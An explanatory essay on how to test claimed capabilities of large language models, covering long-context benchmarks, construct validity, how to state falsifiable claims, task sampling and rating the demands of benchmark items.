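# Testing the Claimed Capabilities of Large AI Models with Broad Sets of Tests

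## What a capability claim says and what a set of tests can show

A large language model is a computer program, trained on vast quantities of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. With each release, the companies that build these models announce that the new one can do things such as write software, solve research problems in mathematics, or read a whole archive of contracts. Academic researchers also make claims, often about what the models cannot do, and forecasters predict what later models will be able to do. Capability testing checks such claims by giving the model tasks and scoring its responses. The method owes much to psychology and education, where examiners have long judged people by their answers.

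In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said that the model could process inputs of up to one million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, put the exact limit at 1,047,576. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, says that a million tokens is more than eight copies of the code of React, a popular programming library, and that the company trained the model to attend reliably to information across the full length. It also reports a test in which testers hid one small fact, the "needle", at various points in texts of different lengths and asked the model for it. GPT-4.1 found the needle at every position and at every length up to the maximum.

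The same announcement gives results for two harder tests. In OpenAI-MRCR, the input is a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs, among many similar requests. The model has to return the response to a particular one of the identical requests, such as the third. When there were two identical requests, GPT-4.1 scored 57.2% at 128,000 tokens and 46.3% at one million. A model that found both responses and picked one at random would be right about half the time. In Graphwalks, the input is a large network of linked points, and the model has to list every point that is a given number of steps from a starting point. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on inputs below 128,000 tokens and 19.0% on longer ones.

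Whether GPT-4.1 could use a million-token input therefore depends on what "use" means. It could accept one and retrieve a single conspicuous fact, but it could not reliably tell two similar passages apart or follow links across the input. Nobody could have learned of these limits from the needle demonstration alone, and OpenAI conceded that few real tasks are so simple. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* similarly ties the value of a long input to whether the model can find the right details and reason with them.

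Performance has remained uneven since GPT-4.1. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight kinds of work with long inputs. Across input lengths up to a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.32 out of 100 at learning from examples in the input, but 49.67 at retrieval. Its retrieval score across lengths up to 128,000 tokens was 84.96.

### Performance and capability

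The 46.3% on OpenAI-MRCR is a *performance*, the result observed on particular questions under particular settings. A *capability* is what a system can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions, such as telling similar passages apart in any document of up to a million tokens. Testers infer capabilities from performances, and they can be wrong because a model may reach the right answer without using the ability in question, or may have the ability but fail because of how the instructions were worded.

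Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly skip this inference and report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. Outside the field, people care whether a model can do mathematics, because they want it to prepare a tax return or teach a child, and hardly anyone cares how it does on a particular set of problems.

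A *task* is a kind of problem, such as summarising a contract or adding two numbers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes it more formally as a mapping from possible inputs to possible outputs. An *item* is a single question within a task, such as "What is 417 plus 268?" A *benchmark* is a published set of items with a fixed scoring rule. The MNIST benchmark consists of small images of handwritten digits, and a system's score is the share it identifies correctly. A *battery* is a planned set of tests run together. To check the million-token claim, a tester might combine the needle test, OpenAI-MRCR, Graphwalks and questions about real contracts, each at several lengths.

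A score by itself supports only a rather narrow conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out conditions under which it is a fair estimate of how the model would do on further items of the same kind: the items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be drawn independently from the same source; and there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, if a model gets 90% of a thousand sums right, a tester can expect about 90% on the next thousand. Any broader conclusion, such as that the model "understands arithmetic", needs additional assumptions that somebody has to defend.

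Understanding, intelligence and reasoning are *constructs*, abstract qualities that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an example from research on analogies. OpenAI's GPT-3 had surpassed human accuracy on three of four tests of analogy and come close to it on the fourth. In one of the four, the test-taker is told that the string abc changes to abd and must make the matching change to pqrs. Martha Lewis and a colleague then rewrote these puzzles with a reshuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The original scores were thus weaker evidence of a general ability to draw analogies than they had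 seemed, presumably because familiarity with the ordinary alphabet had helped the models.

In biology, a *functional assay* measures the activity of a substance or a gene without examining what it is made of. A laboratory can measure how much of a clotting protein a blood sample contains, or it can run a functional assay by mixing the sample with plasma that lacks the protein and timing the clot. The results can differ because some people with haemophilia have a normal amount of the protein in their blood, but it does not work. A capability test is a functional assay of a model. The tester records that the model gave the right sum, but learns little from that alone about the computation that produced it.

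### Why one test is not enough

An arithmetic word problem takes more than arithmetic. The model has to read the story, know that a dozen is twelve, and write its answer in a form that the scoring program recognises. If there are four answers to choose from, it can also be right a quarter of the time by guessing at random. The score alone does not show which of these steps a low-scoring model got wrong, or prove that a high-scoring model got them all right.

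A test score can depend heavily on things other than the capability being tested. GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions, and a scoring program has to pick the model's chosen answer out of its reply. When OpenAI replaced a program that searched for fixed patterns of text with a model that read the reply, the score of the older GPT-4o rose from about 46% to 54%, while GPT-4.1's score moved by less than one percentage point. The gap between the two models shrank by several points, even though GPT-4o knew no more science than before. On MMMU, whose questions come with charts, maps and diagrams, OpenAI notes that many answers can be guessed from the text when the image is missing, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can read a chart.

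Tests that differ in these side requirements can separate them. Suppose one model reads well but cannot add, and another adds well but cannot follow a story. The scores below are invented to show the logic.

| Test | Reads well, cannot add | Adds well, cannot follow a story |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in a story, four answers to choose from | about 25% | about 25% |
| Sum in a story, free answer | near 0% | near 0% |
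| Bare sum, free answer | near 0% | near 100% |
| Question about a story without numbers, free answer | near 100% | near 0% |

The two models look alike on the story sums, and a tester who used nothing else would conclude that neither can do arithmetic. The bare sums show that the second model can. The story without numbers confirms that the second model's difficulty was reading, and shows that the first model's trouble lies elsewhere. The free-answer version shows that the 25% came from guessing.

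There is also a statistical argument for breadth. Kearns reasons that although any one mathematics benchmark may contain wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into the training data, an estimate that draws on many benchmarks should be better, by the law of large numbers. This works only to the extent that the errors differ from test to test, so the variety of the tests matters more than their number. Twenty multiple-choice tests in English, for example, all reward guessing and require English, and averaging their scores corrects neither fault.

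How varied a battery of tests needs to be depends partly on how closely models' rankings on different tests agree. Huang and colleagues tested models on seven long-input abilities. For inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the rankings on any two abilities had an average correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so the tests overlapped a good deal. But the correlation between understanding code and retrieving passages was only 0.07, so knowing how the models ranked on code would barely help predict how they ranked on retrieval.

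### From single tests to broad collections

Modern benchmarks grew out of disappointment with large promises. In 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. That problem and others like it took longer to solve, and DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the work, had trouble telling whether the field was making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, DARPA settled in the late 1980s on a common format with one concrete problem, public data for building systems, and scoring on data the builders had not seen. MNIST, a benchmark for recognising handwritten digits, followed this format. Current methods reach about 99.87% on it, and researchers regard it as solved.

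A single task was enough to test a system that did only one thing. Because language models did many things, tests expanded from individual sets of questions such as SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, to small collections such as SuperGLUE and then to very large ones. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BIG-bench, from 2022, contained over 200 language tasks, and its makers meant it to expose the limitations of models as well as their capabilities.

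*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), from the same year, took the opposite approach. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first listed the uses and qualities that one might want to test, then chose a subset and stated what they had left out. They ran 30 models on 16 core scenarios, each a combination of task, subject area and language, measuring six qualities besides accuracy: calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The extra measures changed the assessment of some models. A system from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6% on a set of questions about stories, but 38.9% when the testers took the worst result across small alterations such as typing errors.

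The other reason for HELM was to make models comparable. Before it, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early one from Anthropic, had not been tested on any of the same datasets in their original papers. Liang and colleagues raised the figure to 96.0%. The work took 4,939 runs, about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Even so, they wrote that no evaluation could cover every use.

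### How quickly benchmarks run out

Researchers built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 BIG-bench tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) records that by February 2025 the latest models scored above 90% on it and developers had stopped including it in their reports. Scores also rose on OpenAI-MRCR. In April 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% at a million tokens when it had to tell apart two identical requests. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 96.3% on a second version of the test, with eight identical requests and lengths between 512,000 and one million tokens.

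By OpenAI's account, ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, was exhausted even faster. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, dates the benchmark to March 2026 and the announcement of Astra's 99.9% score to 3 September. In OpenAI's table, the nearest competitor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, and changed two settings. The 99.9% therefore reflects the model and that harness together, and does not establish that the benchmark is exhausted under other conditions.

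Once several models score near the maximum on a benchmark, its scores no longer show which is more capable. They also may not settle whether the models have the claimed capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older flaws before, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the effect of prior exposure. But it does make the perfect score weak evidence that Astra can exploit software flaws in general.

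Negative claims go out of date just as quickly. The results for GPT-4.1 remain good evidence about that model, but anyone who cited them in late 2026 to show that language models cannot keep track of similar passages in a long text would be wrong.

### Checking a claim and profiling a model

People run batteries of tests for two purposes. One is to profile a model by describing its strengths and weaknesses across many abilities, as HELM and ATLAS do. A profile lists the model's scores on each ability, so a company that wants a model for searching legal files can check the retrieval scores and ignore the code scores. None of these scores refutes a claim about the model, because nobody has made a specific one.

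The other purpose, and the main subject from here on, is to check a claim. The tester picks tests whose results should differ depending on whether the claim is true. A high score on another ability does not make up for failing these tests. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 98.32 at learning from examples does not support a claim that it reliably retrieves passages from a million tokens, and averaging that score with its retrieval score would not test the claim either. But the tester can choose the right tests only after settling what the claim means, and "can use a million-token input" leaves most of that open.

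## Stating a claim so that tests could refute it

OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to attend reliably to information across a million tokens. This could mean that the model has done so at least once, that it nearly always does so, or that it does so better than earlier models. Different results would confirm or refute each of these claims, so a tester has to decide which one to test before choosing the tests.

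### Four kinds of claim

People could make four kinds of claim about a model's ability to multiply two ten-digit numbers without a calculator.

| Claim about the model | Effect of one success | Effect of one failure | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do this at least once | Confirms the claim, if the success is genuine | Almost none | No number of failures strictly refutes it, though many make it unlikely |
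| It does this reliably, say 95% of the time | Almost none | Counts against the claim, and refutes it if "reliably" means "always" | A success rate clearly below 95% on a fair sample |
| It cannot do this | Refutes the claim, if the success is genuine | Supports the claim slightly | One genuine success |
| It does this better than another model | Little, without the other model's results | Little, without the other model's results | A fair comparison in which the other model does as well or better |

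A model has practically no chance of guessing the product of two ten-digit numbers, which has 19 or 20 digits. One correct answer is therefore enough to show that the model can do the task at least once, provided it did not repeat an answer from its training data. But one correct answer is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time is only about 1.2 times as likely to produce it as a model that succeeds 80% of the time. A wrong answer is much stronger evidence, because it is four times as likely from the 80% model, although a 95% model will also make some mistakes. A wrong answer hardly affects the claim that the model can do the task at least once, because the next attempt might succeed.

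A checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) separates papers that claim only that a model behaved in a certain way on one occasion from papers that imply it would do so again. It is easy to slide from the first kind of claim to the second, because a paper makes the second whenever it credits a model with a capacity. By that standard, "the model can multiply ten-digit numbers" is usually a claim about reliability, even if the only evidence for it is a single impressive answer.

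A claim that something cannot be done is easy to refute and hard to establish. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict how the lives of American children had turned out by age 15, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families. All 160 submitted models did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Some people concluded that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this follows only if the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the survey had recorded the things that matter. A language model can similarly fail because of poor instructions, so a claim that it cannot do a task requires evidence of serious effort to get it to succeed, as well as many failures.

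A claim that one model is better than another sometimes holds up on new data even when claims about their exact scores do not. ImageNet is a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. When researchers collected new photographs by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Forecasts add a date to one of these four claims. A single success by 2028 would be enough to confirm "a model will be able to do this by 2028", but not nearly enough to confirm "models will do this reliably by 2028".

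### From an announcement to a testable statement

OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4.1 is a claim about reliability, but nobody could refute it as it stands. A tester would first have to make six choices, and those below are one of many possible sets.

| Part of the statement | What the announcement leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether "attending" means finding a fact, telling passages apart or combining them | Telling similar passages apart |
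| Range of tasks | What kind of text, and what the model has to do with it | Finding a requested clause in an archive of English contracts that contains two to eight clauses of the same type |
| Conditions | The length of the text, the position of the information and the model's settings | 800,000 to one million tokens, with the clause near the beginning, middle or end; a fixed version of the model, fixed instructions, one attempt and no search tool |
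| Success threshold | How often is "reliably" | The right clause at least 95% of the time, on 400 new questions |
| Comparison group | Compared with what | The same model answering the same questions with only the relevant contracts in front of it |
| Result that would count against the claim | Everything | A success rate on the full archives that is below 95% by more than chance would explain |

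The testable statement is then that GPT-4.1, given an archive of English contracts totaling 800,000 to one million tokens, finds the requested clause among two to eight similar ones at least 95% of the time, on its first attempt and without a search tool.

The threshold should depend on the intended use. A law firm whose staff check every clause might accept 80%, while a firm that relies on the answers might want 99%. The short versions help explain a failure. If GPT-4.1 also picks the wrong clause from a handful of contracts, the length of the archive is not the main problem. Other claims might call for a comparison with an older model, a human professional or a simple keyword search.

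GPT-4.1 would probably fail this test, because it often confused two similar passages at that length in OpenAI's own test. But passing would not show that the model can compare clauses or notice that one contract contradicts another. Those claims would require more tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend matching a claim to its evidence with a procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state what they want to conclude, list the conditions under which it would follow, and look for evidence for and against each condition. They then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports and repeat the steps.

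Narrowing a claim is honest when the researcher admits it, but it can also protect the claim from ever failing. If a model does badly with eight similar clauses, its developer can say that the claim was only ever about two. Testers should therefore fix all six parts before they see any results, and treat a narrowed claim as a new one that needs fresh questions. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields, calls for setting minimum scores in advance so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the result. The paper set none for its own trial system and reports the omission as a finding. Its record of the trial does not approve a release.

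### Three accounts of what a test measures

A tester can observe almost directly whether a model finds a clause, but cannot observe reasoning this way. Psychologists have long disagreed about what justifies saying that a test measures a construct like reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three influential answers and asks which suits language models.

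Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, which together form a *nomological network*. On their account, a researcher who wants to test reasoning should first write down the expected relations. Freiesleben takes these from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted theory of human mental abilities. The theory treats reasoning as a broad ability that covers narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but reasoning should have little to do with emotional intelligence. The researcher would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across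 many models whether this score rises with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked instead whether people are justified in how they interpret and use a score. Suppose an accountancy firm wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model that will fill in tax forms. It would have to argue that the score predicts performance on further questions of the same kind, that this performance carries over to other tests of reasoning, and that models that do well on those tests also fill in tax forms correctly. It would then have to show that using the model is a good decision, given the harm mistakes could do. In Kane's account, one weak step can undermine the whole argument.

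Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the most demanding. It holds that a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in whoever takes the test and differences in reasoning cause the differences in scores. No set of test scores could establish this alone for a language model. Researchers would also have to identify the part of the model's computation that amounts to reasoning and show that the scores change when it changes.

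Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account, mainly because of problems with the other two. Researchers who study the insides of language models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. A defender of Borsboom could conclude that nobody should attribute capabilities to models at all, which Freiesleben finds too restrictive because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. A defender could also say that a capability is only a pattern of behaviour. Since good performance on one test does not cause good performance on another, this would leave only correlations between test results, which is what Cronbach and Meehl started from.

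Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's account offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network of relations behind them. Such networks are easier to study in language models than in people, because psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of tests, while running another benchmark on the same models is fairly simple.

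Borsboom's best objection is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." This applies especially to language models, because large models do better than small ones at almost everything. In a mix of large and small models, reasoning scores would therefore rise with working-memory scores even if neither test measured what its name suggests. Kearns found that when researchers use statistics to extract underlying capabilities from benchmark scores, they often get little more than a measure of model size.

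Freiesleben replies that if reasoning has real causes inside a model, they should produce the expected correlations, so the absence of those correlations counts against the claim, and that if there are no such causes, the correlations still partly justify using human terms. The first part of this reply is convincing, but it shows only that the correlations are necessary. Until someone accounts for model size, finding these correlations is weak evidence that a test measures reasoning.

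Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory of human abilities would not lead us to expect. Perhaps one of the two tests is faulty, or perhaps the theory does not fit language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. But if researchers can decide what to blame after seeing the results, they can always spare the claim they like. They should therefore say in advance which missing correlation would make them give it up, just as they should with a success threshold.

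### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two kinds of evidence help show what a test measures. *Convergent evidence* is close agreement between tests of the same construct, and *discriminant evidence* is less close agreement between tests of different constructs. If a new reasoning test ranks models in the same order as a vocabulary test, there is little reason to think it measures reasoning in particular.

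In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several constructs with several methods. For example, a tester might use a multiple-choice test and a free-answer test of reasoning, and the same pair for knowledge. The two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than with the knowledge tests. If the two multiple-choice tests agree most closely, the scores probably depend more on the format than on either ability.

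Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Seventeen covered four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias. They compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

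Benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark could predict its rank on a knowledge benchmark as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark. Among the safety benchmarks, even those for the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or structure agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

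BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models in an order closer to that of the reasoning benchmarks than to that of the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model. A company could therefore announce that its new model is less biased when the model has mainly become better at reasoning.

These comparisons cannot show on their own that a benchmark is bad. Two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because their creators defined reasoning in different but equally sensible ways. The models also varied in size, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) among those with published sizes. If Kearns is right about size, it may explain much of the agreement between capability benchmarks. A high score on a reasoning benchmark would then be weak evidence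 that a model is good at reasoning specifically, because the score would mostly reflect the model's size.

### How researchers and companies state their claims

Many benchmarks are vague about what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

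Of these benchmarks, 78.2% included a definition of what they were meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that was both explicit and widely agreed. A contested definition isn't necessarily a bad one, and stating it at least shows readers which meaning the researchers intended.

Many articles also lacked other parts of a testable claim. 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance. These percentages are somewhat uncertain. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is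 the agreement expected by chance. They could easily differ, for example, on whether a definition is contested.

Published scores often omit the conditions under which the testers obtained them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a database of about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. They looked for a few basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where developers and outside testers had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outside testers gave 16.6% of them on average. The database also has a field for a link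 to a plan published before testing, which was empty for every benchmark.

These omissions would matter less if different testers usually got the same result. That usually can't be checked, because only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Three organisations had reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Whether GPT-5 solves at least 95% of these problems therefore depends on whose score is used. Reuel and colleagues think different settings probably explain such gaps. However, some of the disagreements in the database may be mistakes, because the software that recognises different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a check.

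Claims that one model is better than another are especially vulnerable to such differences. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Eight gave results from rerunning the rival models under a single setup, and 22 used some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. If settings alone can move a score by several points, a lead over a copied score may come from the settings rather than the models.

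Developers also claim that a new design feature or training method has improved their model. This is a comparison too, between the model with the change and the same model without it. The 40 reports contained 73 claims of novelty in design or training. For 19 of them, the developers had made that comparison while keeping model size and training data constant. For another 20, they had changed other things at the same time, and for 34 they had made no comparison.

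The study did not cover closed commercial models such as GPT-5. Language models also did the coding, and a program checked that their quotations were genuine, but no person had checked their judgements, so the counts are approximate. Fair comparisons are still possible. In 2023 the French company Mistral reran all the models it compared with its Mistral 7B, using the same procedure for each.

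## Choosing tasks that cover the claim

Once a claim has a stated range of tasks, the tester has to choose which ones to try. For example, the claim that GPT-4.1 finds the right clause in an archive of contracts at least 95% of the time covers every clause that anyone might ask for, but a tester can try only a few hundred. Whether the results hold for the rest depends on how the tester chose the questions and whether the list they came from was complete.

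### Four ways to draw from a list

Suppose a law firm has a log of the 10,000 clause requests its staff made last year. Of these, 7,000 concerned leases, 2,500 employment contracts and 500 loans. A tester could choose questions in several ways.

| Method | Example | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience sampling: take what is at hand | An existing benchmark of published contracts | A conclusion about those questions, and about the firm's own only if someone can argue that the two are alike |
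| Targeted sampling: pick tasks for a special reason | The requests with the most nearly identical clauses | One failure refutes the claim that the model never fails, but the failure rate is a poor guide to everyday requests |
| Rule-based sampling: take everything that meets a written rule | Every request about a lease signed since 2015 | A conclusion about requests that meet the rule |
| Random sampling: draw by lot | 400 requests from the whole log | An estimate for the whole log, with a margin of error |

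A random draw of 400 requests would include only about 20 about loans, too few to judge them separately. In *stratified* sampling, the tester divides the log into groups and draws from each, for example 150 requests about leases, 150 about employment and 100 about loans. Suppose the model then finds 98%, 96% and 70% of the clauses in these groups. Weighted by each group's share of the log, its success rate is about 96%, which fits the general claim but hides a serious weakness with loans. Without the weights, the rate would be about 90%, because loans make up a quarter of the test but only a twentieth of the log.

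### Where the list comes from

Testers can only sample tasks that are on their list. A firm can log its own tasks, but nobody has a list of everything that falls under "reasoning" or "general intelligence". To check a claim that broad, testers need an outline of the field, and they usually use an existing one.

The best-known classifications of abilities come from the study of humans. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, for example, groups narrow abilities under broad ones, and a tester can look for tasks that require each of them. Psychologists developed the theory largely by studying which test scores correlate across people.

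Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used this theory in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They divided these abilities into ten equally weighted domains, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

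The totals weight all domains equally, regardless of how much each matters for a particular job. A high total can also hide the complete lack of an ability. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storing memories would score 90%, even though, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, it would have a kind of amnesia.

The map may also fit machines badly. Researchers who build a theory on differences between people have little reason to list an ability that practically every adult has, such as remembering a simple instruction for a minute, but a model may lack it. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do not assume that people and AI systems share one structure of abilities. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they wrote that working memory and processing speed, which correspond to two of the ten domains,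 reveal little about AI systems. Still, a map of human abilities is a natural choice for testing a claim that compares a model with an educated adult.

Testers can also draw tasks from records of real work. Occupational databases list what people in each job do, and surveys can record how often they do it, so testers can give common tasks more weight. This suits a claim such as "the model can do a paralegal's job". But to turn an entry such as "review contracts for errors" into a test, someone has to find actual contracts and establish what the errors are. The lists also describe how people divide up work today, and they may divide it differently with a capable model.

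A language model can also write the tasks. This costs little, and the tester can request exactly the kind of task that is missing, such as a question that requires advanced chemistry but almost no calculation. However, a model may keep producing the kinds of task that were common in its training data, and its answers can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues left out any benchmark whose makers reported using AI-generated content. Model-written tasks are probably more useful for filling a gap that a tester has already found than for deciding what the whole set of tests should cover.

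### Rating what each item demands

In 2021, Songül Tolan and colleagues used worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks to record whether various tasks required each of 14 capabilities. Zhou and colleagues built on this work by rating how much of a capability each item requires, which they call the item's *demand level*. Their method and collection of items are called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

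They wrote 18 rubrics, or rating guides. Eleven cover abilities such as understanding text, logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared in books or online. *Volume* reflects how long the item would take a competent person. For example, a model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth rating, *unguessability*, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing, which is 75% with four options.

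Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and has three example items for each level. A puzzle about what follows from four statements about overlapping groups might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, they aimed for items at level *l* that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) could solve, which means practically everyone at level 1, one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3. They took this pattern from education statistics and did not calibrate the scales by testing people.

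Zhou and colleagues took their items from benchmarks published in 2024. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for titles containing "bench" and added benchmarks they found elsewhere. They excluded benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 scored above 75%, as well as tasks with long answers or several valid ones. This left 20 benchmarks containing 63 tasks, and they drew up to 500 items at random from each task. They then removed items that seemed faulty, had no usable ratings or were hard to grade, which left 16,108 of the original 21,996.

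The random draws support conclusions about items in these 63 tasks that pass the same filters. But the 63 tasks are not a fair sample of what people ask models to do, and excluding benchmarks that were easy for GPT-4 should lower scores.

GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when all ratings are identical and 0 when they are as scattered as random ones. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

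Another model, DeepSeek-V3, did almost as well, with an average of 0.83, so the ratings do not depend heavily on GPT-4o. But people who had not worked on the paper might agree less with one another. Even with an index of 0.86, ratings could also often differ by one level on a scale of only six.

### What 20 benchmarks turned out to demand

Zhou and colleagues compared each benchmark's *demand profile*, the ratings of all its items, with what its makers said it measured. They called a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its items' ratings on that scale averaged at least level 2 and had a standard deviation of at least 1. They called it *specific* if its items averaged below level 2 on everything its makers had not meant to measure.

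They concluded that none of the 20 benchmarks was both. Only five were sensitive to any ability their makers had named. Nine were sensitive only to other things, and six were not sensitive to anything. The table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | What its makers said it measured | What it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
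| TimeQA | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analytical skills | Atypicality |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge, extracting facts about patients, and arithmetic | Attention and scanning |
| OmniMath | Mathematical reasoning at Olympiad level | Logical reasoning and abstraction, but also attention and picking out relevant information |

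Some of these verdicts are debatable. MedCalcBench was meant to test whether a model can extract facts about a patient, which presumably requires attention and scanning. Zhou and colleagues counted that demand as unintended because they had interpreted the benchmark's aims as testing only quantitative reasoning and two kinds of knowledge.

The rule about variation is also strict. A benchmark of only level-4 logic problems would fail it, even though every item requires strong logic. That benchmark could still show whether a model can solve level-4 problems, but if the model cannot, the benchmark would not show what level it can reach. The result is therefore good evidence that the benchmarks poorly measure *how much* of an ability a model has, and weaker evidence that they do not involve the ability at all.

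Demand profiles can also explain why a model does well on one "reasoning" benchmark and badly on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained to reason step by step, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the harder of two sets of Olympiad problems. A typical GSM8K item needs level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logic, well below the model's estimated abilities of 4.5 and 4.3. Items in the harder Olympiad set need about level 4, and sometimes 5.

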